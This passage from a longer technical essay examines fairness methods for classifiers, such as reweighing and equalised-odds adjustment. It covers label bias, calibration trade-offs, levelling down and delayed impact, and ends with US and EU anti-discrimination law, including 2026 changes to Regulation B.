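So reweighing can compensate for wrong labels up to a point without changing them, but even the stronger weights fail when two kinds of bias cancel out in the totals. Suppose Group B has 300 ill and 900 healthy people, and the blood test separates them perfectly. The data leave out two-thirds of the healthy people, and doctors record half of the ill people as healthy. That leaves 150 recorded cases among 600 people. The recorded rate is 25%, the same as the true rate, so the weights change nothing. Yet half of the people with an abnormal test are recorded as healthy, and with slightly more mislabelling the classifier would treat none of them. The equal-opportunity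 constraint still works in this case if Group B isn't too large.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the best rule is equally unreliable for everyone. They also showed why a post-processing method can achieve the same result. This kind of bias lowers the recorded probabilities in Group B, in the example from 90% to 45% and from 10% to 5%, without changing the order in which people are ranked. The best equal-opportunity classifier therefore uses a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues' adjustment does. The hospital must keep the scores to do this, because an ordinary yes-or-no classifier has already rejected everyone in Group B.

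The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the groups have equal base rates, the best rule is equally accurate in both, and the bias affects a group's positive people at random. The last assumption would fail if doctors mostly missed mild cases with a normal blood test, because the recorded cases would no longer be representative. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates with the example of crimes that are about equally common across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. The assumption is much harder to defend for many illnesses and for loan repayment.

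### Weights for a decision-maker who leans one way

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) model label errors differently. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. Someone who tries to be accurate but is biased against one group might produce such labels. If the criterion is demographic parity, this implies that the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group.

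Weighting the group's records can reverse this. Positive records get a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and negative records 1 / (1 + e^λ), which multiplies the odds by e^λ. Because λ isn't known in advance, Jiang and Nachum find it by repeated retraining, much as Zeng and colleagues find their thresholds. After each round, Jiang and Nachum raise λ if the group's rate of positive predictions is below the overall rate and lower it if it is above.

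Jiang and Nachum proved that, with the correct λ and enough data, a sufficiently flexible classifier approaches the true labels. Their method leaves the labels unchanged, which they consider an advantage because changing them might amount to training on falsified data.

Missed diagnoses don't fit the method's assumption. In the hospital example, the bias divided the odds of a recorded illness by 11 for people with an abnormal test but by only 2.1 for people with a normal one, so no single multiplier can restore both probabilities. Any multiplier between about 1.2 and 19 would still lead the hospital to treat the right people. The method fails more seriously when the groups really differ. If the illness is truly rarer in Group B, the method corrects for a bias that isn't in the records. Equal opportunity and equalised odds add another difficulty because they refer to the true labels, which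 nobody has. For these criteria, the method has to use weights based on group and recorded label instead.

On five common datasets and four fairness criteria, Jiang and Nachum's method left the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons with ordinary training, a post-processing method and constrained training. These results can't show that it recovers the truth, because the test labels come from the same records as the training labels. Jiang and Nachum's experiment on handwritten digits is more informative on this point, because they changed the label of a random fifth of the training images to "2" but tested on correct labels. Ordinary training got 88.2% right, constrained training 94.1% and their weights 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on the true labels. But they told the method that 10% of the digits should be 2s, and a hospital would rarely know the corresponding figure for an illness.

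### Tests with injected bias

Akpinar and colleagues simulated the situation in Blum and Stangl's theorem, using data that lacked some of the minority's positive people. They trained the model under equalised odds, which also works for this type of bias. With 300 training examples, the model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of people. With 3,000 it agreed on 94%, and with 30,000 on 98%. The model had only seven parameters, so a realistic one would probably need more data. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than training under equalised odds when at most a fifth of the minority's positive people were missing. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment gave very similar results.

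Agreement fell sharply when base rates differed. With a base rate of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of the minority, worse than a coin toss. The best classifier has unequal true positive rates in such a population, about 60% and 86%, so the constraint rules it out. Label bias also reduced agreement, as Blum and Stangl's analysis of equalised odds predicts. Akpinar and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, the more promising constraint, in this setting.

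In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) added bias to the training records of four real datasets and a synthetic one, but left the test records unchanged. They removed people in 100 different combinations and, separately, tried ten levels of label bias, changing up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Many fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's weights and exponentiated gradient stayed stable, although reweighing left larger gaps in error rates than the other two. The gaps left by the equalised-odds adjustment were also stable when people were missing, except on the German credit data.

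This is the best experimental evidence that reweighing can withstand biased data, but its stability is only a modest advantage, because plain logistic regression was also fairly stable and often fairer than the fairness methods. The experiment also treats the original records as correct, though they may themselves be biased. Sharma and colleagues add a theorem that puts an upper limit on reweighing's error when people are missing from the data. Even in the best case, that limit is 16 times the error of the best possible classifier. If that classifier is wrong about more than 6.25% of people, the theorem does not rule out reweighing being wrong about everyone.

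Real labelling errors are harder to study because someone has to find the correct labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a test on celebrity photographs whose annotators had disagreed about features such as whether a mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels brought an improvement of about 10% in the F1 score, which combines how many of the positives a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right. Using the original labels with an explicit model of the annotators' bias achieved part of that improvement.

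### Two situations that no such test can tell apart

The hospital's records would look the same if doctors had missed nothing and Group B really had half as many cases. Treating nobody in Group B would then make the fewest mistakes. To choose between the two explanations, someone has to find out how doctors examine people.

Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result using two situations in which every label is correct. In the first, group membership affects whether people repay loans, and a person's financial activity depends only on whether they are someone who repays. The most accurate score combines financial activity with the group, or with a proxy such as the language spoken at home. In the second, group membership affects wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone, so the most accurate score is wealth.

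Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint statistics in both situations. An applicant from one group might have a 50% chance of repaying, and an applicant from the other a 98% chance. In the first situation, the two could have the same financial activity and differ only in their group, so the accurate score looks like profiling. In the second, one is richer. Equalised odds requires the same correction in both situations, and it ranks the two applicants equally. Many people would welcome that in the first situation but object to it in the second, where the lender would be ignoring a real difference in wealth.

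No test that uses only predictions, outcomes and groups can tell the two situations apart. This applies to demographic parity and calibration as much as to equalised odds, and reweighing would also assign the same weights in both. Even a lender with all the features couldn't distinguish them, because wealth in the second situation equals the sum of the two features in the first, and the data are compatible with either causal explanation. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of equalised odds is a reason to investigate and does not prove unfairness. That seems right, but running the adjustment automatically after every violation skips the investigation.

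### Errors in the group records

Both methods need people's groups in the past data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes that post-processing needs them again at decision time. Random errors in the past group records make the groups look more alike and weaken the correction. If a fifth of the hospital's patients had the wrong group on file, Kamiran and Calders' weight for a recorded case in Group B would fall from 1.5 to 1.25.

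Awasthi and colleagues worked out when the equalised-odds adjustment still helps. They assume that the firm learns each new person's true group and that only the past records contain errors. The adjustment can't widen the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group records are unrelated to the classifier's predictions.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong records in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

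The earlier classifier has false and true positive rates of 10% and 60% in one group and 30% and 80% in the other. If 20% of the group records are wrong at random, the groups appear to differ by 12 points instead of 20. The firm then reverses about 11% of the relevant decisions instead of about 17%. This weaker adjustment shrinks the true gaps from 20 points to about 7 and raises error from 25% to 27.7%, instead of 29.2%.

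The second condition is easy to meet, since even assigning people to groups by coin toss satisfies it. The first is easier to violate. It plausibly holds if a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but it probably fails if both the guess and the prediction rely on postcodes. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation can leave the classifier less fair than it was before the adjustment.

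Some firms may never learn anyone's true group. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, consider people who report their group through a randomising device. With two groups, the device might give the true answer 75% of the time and the other answer 25%. The firm can't be sure of any individual's group, but it knows these probabilities.

If the firm runs the ordinary adjustment on the reported groups and uses those reports for new decisions, it can wrongly conclude that its decisions are fair. With the same classifier and equal groups, the error rates would match perfectly across the reported groups but still differ by almost 14 points across the true groups. Mozannar and colleagues therefore estimate the true gaps from the reported ones. When the groups are the same size within each outcome, a gap of 10 points between reported groups means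 a true gap of 20. Their method trains a roughly fair classifier on half of the data, without using the reports as an input, then adjusts the decisions on the other half using these corrected figures.

More privacy requires more data. Under the guarantee for measuring the gap, reducing the share of true answers from 75% to 60% multiplies the number of records needed by 16.

A firm can also predict each person's group. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) adjust decisions using the predicted probability of belonging to each group. Their method guarantees fairness if these probabilities are multicalibrated, which means that they match the true shares within many overlapping subsets of people, not just overall.

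### How many cases a reliable check needs

Hardt and colleagues treat the shares in the data as exact, setting aside sampling error. This is reasonable for 300,000 credit scores but less reasonable for a few thousand court records.

Woodworth and colleagues considered a simple test that raises an alarm when the observed gap in either error rate exceeds α/2. It distinguishes a true gap of zero from one of at least α, with a probability of error below δ, if the number of cases is greater than

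16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × share of the rarest combination of group and outcome).

Under the formula, a firm needs about 830,000 cases to tell a zero gap from a 5-point gap with 95% confidence if the rarest combination makes up 5% of the data.

The bound guarantees that this many cases are enough, but the firm may need fewer. A rough calculation with the normal distribution gives about 80,000, assuming that each group's members with the outcome in question make up 5% of the data and that the classifier is right about half of them. Even by this estimate, a dataset of 5,000 people is large enough to reliably distinguish a gap from zero only if the gap is at least about 20 points. Many comparisons on the standard fairness datasets depend on much smaller differences.

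### When the population changes

A firm sets its thresholds or weights using past data and then applies the classifier to new people. The results depend on what has changed since that data was collected.

If a group's base rate changes but its repayers and defaulters look the same as before, equalised odds still holds. Suppose the bank in the loan table has adjusted its decisions to a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups, and the share of Group 2 who would repay then rises from 30% to 45%. Both rates stay the same, and the group's approval rate rises from 37.5% to about 44%. The thresholds are still fair by Hardt and colleagues' standard, but they may no longer be the most profitable.

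A change in the mix of applicants is more damaging, even if each kind of applicant repays as often as before. Suppose a group has 100 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 100 with a 50% chance, and the bank lends only to the first kind. Its true positive rate is 64%, because 90 of the 140 expected repayers get loans. If the next 200 applicants include 50 of the first kind and 150 of the second, the rate drops to 38%, or 45 of 120. If the other group's rate also started at 64% and stayed there, the two groups would now be 27 points apart under the same lending rule.

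The way outcomes are recorded can change too. If doctors had missed 90% of the cases in Group B, Blum and Stangl's weight for a recorded case would be 19. If the hospital then started to examine everyone properly and retrained on the new records with the old weight, the 50 ill people among the 500 in Group B with a normal blood test would outweigh the 450 healthy ones. The classifier would then recommend treatment for all of Group B. Recomputing the weights from the new counts avoids this.

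Sharma and colleagues suggest testing a classifier before its release by injecting the range of biases that the firm thinks plausible and seeing how accuracy and fairness change. The firm could simulate changes in its applicants in the same way, but only those it has thought of.

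## Who gains and who loses when error rates are equalised?

Equalised odds conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a positive decision should be equally reliable for every group. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay a loan. In both groups, the bank approves 60% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay.

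| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 300 | 180 |
| Would default | 500 | 700 |
| Would default, approved | 75 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.4% |

One approval in five is a mistake in both groups, yet a defaulter in Group 1 is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in Group 2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from simple arithmetic:

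false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

Here p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Correct approvals make up p × (true positive rate) of the group. For each correct approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, in this case a quarter. Dividing the wrong approvals' share of the group by 1 − p, the share who default, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

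The bank could equalise both error rates by approving 60% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in each group. It would then approve 180 repayers and 105 defaulters in Group 2, so only 63% of the people it approved there would repay, compared with 80% in Group 1.

A public dispute about COMPAS arose from this arithmetic. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the scores, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found both statements correct for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPVs and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as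 for white defendants.

A difference in false positive rates matters most when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating adds 12 months to a sentence and the rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months longer in the group with the higher rate.

The same conflict exists for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration in a strict sense, in which 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 turn out positive in every group. They also wanted truly positive people to have the same average score in both groups, and truly negative people too. When base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can do all this. The reason is that the average of a calibrated score equals the group's base rate, which means that

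p × (1 − average score of positive people) = (1 − p) × (average score of negative people).

Suppose each group's average score equals its base rate, and people in the positive class average 0.7 in both groups. People in the negative class must then average 0.3 in a group with a 50% base rate and about 0.13 in a group with a 30% base rate. When base rates differ, each class can have the same average score in both groups only if everyone in the positive class scores 1 and everyone in the negative class scores 0.

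Calibration matters in practice because judges would have a reason to consider race if the same risk score meant a higher chance of reoffending for one race than for another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes this point about decision-makers in general and proposes measuring miscalibration by the difference between the groups' outcomes at the same score. For the bank that has equalised its error rates, this difference is 17 percentage points among approved applicants, so a second lender who saw only the approvals would have a reason to charge Group 2 more. The bank can limit this problem by keeping its calibrated score on file and changing only the decisions.

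### Keeping calibration and one error rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a score that has to stay calibrated can satisfy only a single condition from equalised odds or a relaxed version of it, such as the same average score for repayers in both groups, or the same weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Meeting a second condition again requires perfect prediction.

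Their method deliberately discards information about the group with the better predictions. Suppose repayers average 0.7 in Group 1 and 0.6 in Group 2, with base rates of 50% and 30% as before. The bank picks half of Group 1 at random and replaces their scores with 0.5, the group's base rate. Those scores are still calibrated, because half of any random sample from Group 1 would repay. Repayers in Group 1 now average 0.6 as well. The share of scores to replace is

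(0.7 − 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.5) = ½.

Defaulters in Group 1 also move towards the base rate, from an average of 0.3 to 0.4, while defaulters in Group 2 stay at 0.17. Closing the gap between repayers has therefore widened the gap between defaulters from 13 points to 23. If repayers in Group 2 averaged only 0.45, the bank could not match them at all, because even if everyone in Group 1 were given a score of 0.5, its repayers would still have a higher average.

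Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated score can meet the condition with fewer errors unless the bank can predict better for Group 2. They had reservations about their own solution, because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and requires the bank to ignore information about randomly chosen people. In their tests, it worked without much loss of accuracy only on heart-disease records, where the groups were already nearly equal. On census income data, equalising one error rate between men and women widened the gap in the other. The method failed on COMPAS, because matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than a constant guess. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most practical settings.

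### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most statistical criteria, including equal error rates, are not necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (2022) sets out the argument. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict who will toss heads. Predicting "heads" whenever the label is above one half seems perfectly fair. Now send the people to two rooms, with these invented numbers:

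| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that favour heads | 50 people, 90% chance | 50 people, 60% chance |
| Coins that favour tails | 50 people, 10% chance | 50 people, 40% chance |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The base rates are equal and the same rule applies to everyone, yet both error rates differ by 30 points between the rooms. Raising the true positive rate in Room 2 to 90% would require predicting "heads" for three-quarters of the people whose coins favour tails. Hedden examined eleven criteria in a similar case and found that only calibration was satisfied.

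*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2018) makes the related statistical argument that a decision-maker who holds everyone to the same threshold will usually produce unequal error rates, because risk is spread differently within each group. Economists and statisticians call this infra-marginality, and it has long complicated tests for discrimination by human decision-makers. A group with many people near the threshold will have more errors however carefully the bank treats them. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of the decisions.

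In reply, *People are not coins* holds that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

That paper's title points to the analogy's weakness. Unlike a coin's label, which gives its true chance, a person's score depends on what the lender knows. If a bank has ten years of records on one group and one year on the other, scores in the second group will cluster in the middle, as in Room 2, even if its members are just as predictable. Better records could then close the gap. The objection is convincing when the spread of risk reflects real differences between people, but much less so when it results from limited data. Error rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

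Philosophers also disagree about whether calibration deserves its special status. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that fairness requires it in some cases but not in others, so a conclusion about one example does not generalise. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common claim that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" in every group. One difficulty is that a score of 0.6 can be accurate for women as a whole even if 80% of the younger women with that score repay their loans and only 40% of the older ones do.

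### Making one group worse off

Suppose a screening programme finds 90% of future lung cancers among white patients and 70% among Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients, which raises their detection rate to 80%, but lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital can still equalise the rates by finding fewer cancers among white patients. If each group has 100 future cancers, the programme would then miss ten more among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

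Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and use cancer screening as their main example. They trace it to the usual aim of equalising a rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing uncertain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such decisions, so the best solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. The earlier yes-or-no example, in which equalised odds raised the error in both groups, is an especially bad case.

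Reweighing can have the same effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran AIF360's sample code for it on the German credit data, and the gap closed partly because results improved for women and partly because they worsened for men. They found the same pattern with another method in Fairlearn. Reporting only the size of the gap hides this, so researchers should also publish each group's rate.

A loss for one group is easier to defend when another group gains from it. If a university has 100 places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this justification, and also accept levelling down as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon, for instance, suspended all marriage licences while the state's law on same-sex marriage was in dispute. But missing one patient's cancer does not help another patient, and they find that people who build fair classifiers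 rarely offer either justification.

They propose minimum standards instead of equality. A hospital might have to find at least 80% of cancers in every group, and finding fewer in a group already above that level would not help it meet the standard. On the US census data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level without changing the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, as one would expect when only one group's predictions change.

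### Coin tosses between similar people

Equalised odds often requires random decisions, and *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects the objections to them. Random decisions waste information that the firm already has. They also treat similar people differently, since chance determines who loses out, and those people are not necessarily the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict. A group may also end up with decisions that none of its members would have preferred.

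The adjustment gives everyone between the two thresholds the same chance of approval, even though their scores differ. This makes it hard to defend as a fair lottery among people with equal claims to something scarce. A firm can better address the objections with the remedies described earlier: choosing equal opportunity, permitting a small gap, or letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. But these work best with a score, and a firm that has only yes-or-no predictions usually still has to rely on chance.

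### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A loan that ends in default can harm the borrower as well as the bank. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which Hardt co-wrote, models this with credit scores. In its simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and someone with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers break even on average when their chance of repaying is two-thirds.

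A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Between two-thirds and 80%, a loan raises the borrower's credit score on average but loses the bank money, so a fairness rule that makes the bank lend to more of a group's members in this range helps that group. If the rule pushes lending much further down, the group's average score falls. Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can cause this. The risk is greater for a small group, because lending more to that group then costs the bank less than changing its decisions about everyone else.

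They tested the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect on their scores was close to that of maximising profit alone. When the bank lost ten times as much as it gained, neither criterion lowered the average. The evidence therefore counts mainly against demographic parity, the criterion that reweighing targets.

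Equal opportunity can also do harm by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 95% chance of repaying | 30 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 70, with a 10% chance | 50, with a 60% chance |
| Loans without a fairness rule | 30 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 61% |

Group A gets fewer loans, but its true positive rate is higher because its good borrowers are easy to identify. The four-to-one bank can equalise the rates by lending to risky people in Group B or by refusing good borrowers in Group A. Refusing is cheaper, so the bank makes about 23 loans in Group A instead of 30 and changes nothing in Group B.

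These results depend on the model, which follows average scores over a single round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does no harm. Liu and colleagues also point out that a bank may underestimate how well a disadvantaged group repays. If so, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

If a bank can predict the effects of its loans, it can aim for good effects directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain while capping lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that lets the user limit the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects. Both approaches need good data on what happens to people after the decision, which few lenders collect.

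### Who pays for poor predictions?

Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria by the incentives they create. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, leaving creditworthy people in that group without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, so it bears the cost of its uncertainty. It can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which the applicants cannot do. Equalised odds strengthens this incentive, as in the credit-score case study.

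The argument depends on the lender responding by predicting better, but the lender can also approve fewer people. Refusing everyone satisfies equalised odds, and in the earlier yes-or-no example this was the cheapest option once false positives became costly enough. The lender then earns nothing and has a strong incentive to look for better data. Until it finds some, though, the applicants go without loans, so the lender's uncertainty harms them too.

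The example with Groups A and B allows a more exact test. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. Its profit is 60 units without a fairness rule and 54.7 under equal opportunity. Now suppose new data would identify 15 people among the uncertain 50 in Group B who have a 95% chance of repaying. Without the rule, the data would add 11 units to the bank's profit. Under equal opportunity, the data would add 16, which gives the bank a stronger incentive to collect it, because the bank could also restore nearly all the loans it had cut in Group A.

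However, the incentive favours whichever group has the lower true positive rate, which here is the group that already gets more loans. Perfect predictions for Group A would be worth 13 units without the rule but less than 5 with it, since the bank could not use them to approve more people in that group. In the 2003 credit data, Black repayers were among the least likely to qualify under ordinary thresholds, so the incentive would have worked as Hardt and colleagues intended, but the criterion does not guarantee this elsewhere.

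If better records cost more than the profit they would recover, a bank will accept the loss rather than invest in them. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) finds that better information can reduce the harm that parity rules do, so the benefits of investing can go beyond the bank's own profit.

Under a minimum standard, the bank cannot comply by making fewer loans in Group A. If it must approve at least 75% of repayers in each group, it has to make about 18 more loans in Group B, to people with a 60% chance of repaying. This cuts its profit to about 42 units and raises the value of the new data to 29 units, far more than under equal opportunity. Until the bank has the data, though, those 18 borrowers lose an average of 15 points by Liu and colleagues' figures. A standard set too high can therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, and a bank that finds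 it too expensive may stop lending altogether.

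## May a decision-maker use these methods, and who does?

Whether a bank may lawfully use either method depends largely on when the method uses people's group membership. Reweighing uses it only to compute the weights. If the finished classifier doesn't take group membership as an input, two applicants with identical records get the same answer. The equalised-odds adjustment uses group membership for every decision, so applicants from different groups can get different answers even if their records are identical. Under the credit thresholds that Small and colleagues published, a Black applicant with a score of 24 would have a 97.2% chance of a loan, while a white applicant with the same score would have no chance.

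Reweighing loses this advantage if a flexible classifier keeps the group as an input, because it then applies separate thresholds in all but name.

### Treatment and impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it harms one group more without good reason. For example, a bank that refuses all mortgages below $100,000 may turn away far more Black than white families. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, describes disparate impact in lending as a discriminatory effect with no legitimate business justification.

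Both methods are meant to reduce differences in outcomes between groups, which disparate-impact law addresses. But a firm that reduces them by treating the groups differently may be liable for disparate treatment. Most of the legal argument is about when such an adjustment counts as disparate treatment.

Deleting the sex column from the data is not always a defence, because some laws also cover proxies for sex. Kamiran and Calders cite Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which forbids treating a woman less favourably because of her sex or because of a characteristic that women generally have.

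### Hiring in the United States

Congress has ruled out equalised-odds adjustment for most employment tests. In the 1980s, government job agencies ranked applicants on a general aptitude test only against others of the same race, so applicants with equal raw scores could receive different reported results. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group.

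Hardt and colleagues' method uses different cut-offs for different groups, so using it for a hiring test is almost certainly unlawful. A program that scores résumés is arguably a test under the Act, though the Act predates such programs and does not mention them.

Reweighing changes how an employer builds the test but doesn't alter anyone's result afterwards. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who passed. (The 118 firefighters in one of Friedler and colleagues' datasets took this exam.) The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. But it added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race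 a fair chance.

Legal scholars disagree about how much protection this gives. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat fairness methods as a kind of affirmative action. This would be a problem because courts had come to reject fixed numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever their purpose. The comparison with reweighing is imperfect, since an admissions bonus applies to a current applicant, while Kamiran and Calders' weights apply to past records. Ho and Xiang saw more hope in the cases on government contracts, which allow numerical remedies if an organisation can point to its own past discrimination. That might help a company whose hiring records show bias, but it would not help a mortgage lender whose labels are correct.

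Pauline Kim replied in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this analysis has the wrong starting point. She argued that building a model involves many choices, and that a designer can consider race in some of them without discriminating against white people. Only a step that does discriminate needs the special justification that affirmative action requires.

Kim's argument seems strongest when the weights correct labels that are known to be biased, because nobody is entitled to benefit from a prejudiced decision. It is weaker when the labels are accurate, since reweighing then lowers some people's predictions only because others in their group did well. A model can also reach the same result through proxies, which Lipton and colleagues consider no less suspect than using the group openly. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard has probably strengthened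 the stricter view.

### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A separate threshold for women treats applicants differently by sex, so the same objection to the adjustment applies in lending as in hiring, even though the Act has no provision like section 106.

Lenders also have trouble getting the data. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally bars them from asking about an applicant's race or sex, except for home loans, where they have to ask. To use either method, a credit-card company would usually have to guess race or sex from names and addresses, and those guesses would contain the errors that Awasthi and colleagues studied.

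Until recently, disparate-impact law gave lenders a reason to look for fairer models, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), an executive order of April 23, 2025 told agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law permits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then amended Regulation B, saying the changes clarified what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires. The final rule appeared on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the rule removes every reference to disparate impact or an "effects test" from the regulation.

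The bureau argues, in part, that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims are available under every antidiscrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

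Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Lenders still face some risk from disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep analysing it, because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. It also tells them to concentrate on disparate treatment and on proxies for protected groups. That advice complicates the use of reweighing without a group column, because the method works partly by changing how much the model relies on proxies.

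The retreat has also narrowed what was probably the best legal basis for a group-specific threshold. The Act lets lenders run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get loans, and a lower cut-off for one group could have been part of such a programme. The new rule prohibits some of these programmes, and Mondaq notes the bureau's concern that for-profit programmes based on race, colour, national origin or sex may be unconstitutional. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance encouraging such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). A US lender therefore has less reason to use either method than in early 2025, and the equalised-odds adjustment has become riskier.

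### The European Union

European law makes a similar distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination, and it can forbid using group membership even where doing so improves predictions. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance. Men have more accidents, but on March 1, 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that, from December 21, 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less. The same rule would presumably apply to an insurer that looked up each customer's sex to set a threshold.

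The law permits some "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits that the same court set in cases about hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that favoured candidates with weaker qualifications. A lower threshold for women looks more like the two rules the court rejected, because it is automatic and can select a woman with a lower score than a rejected man. An employer could answer that the score underrates women, but would need evidence.

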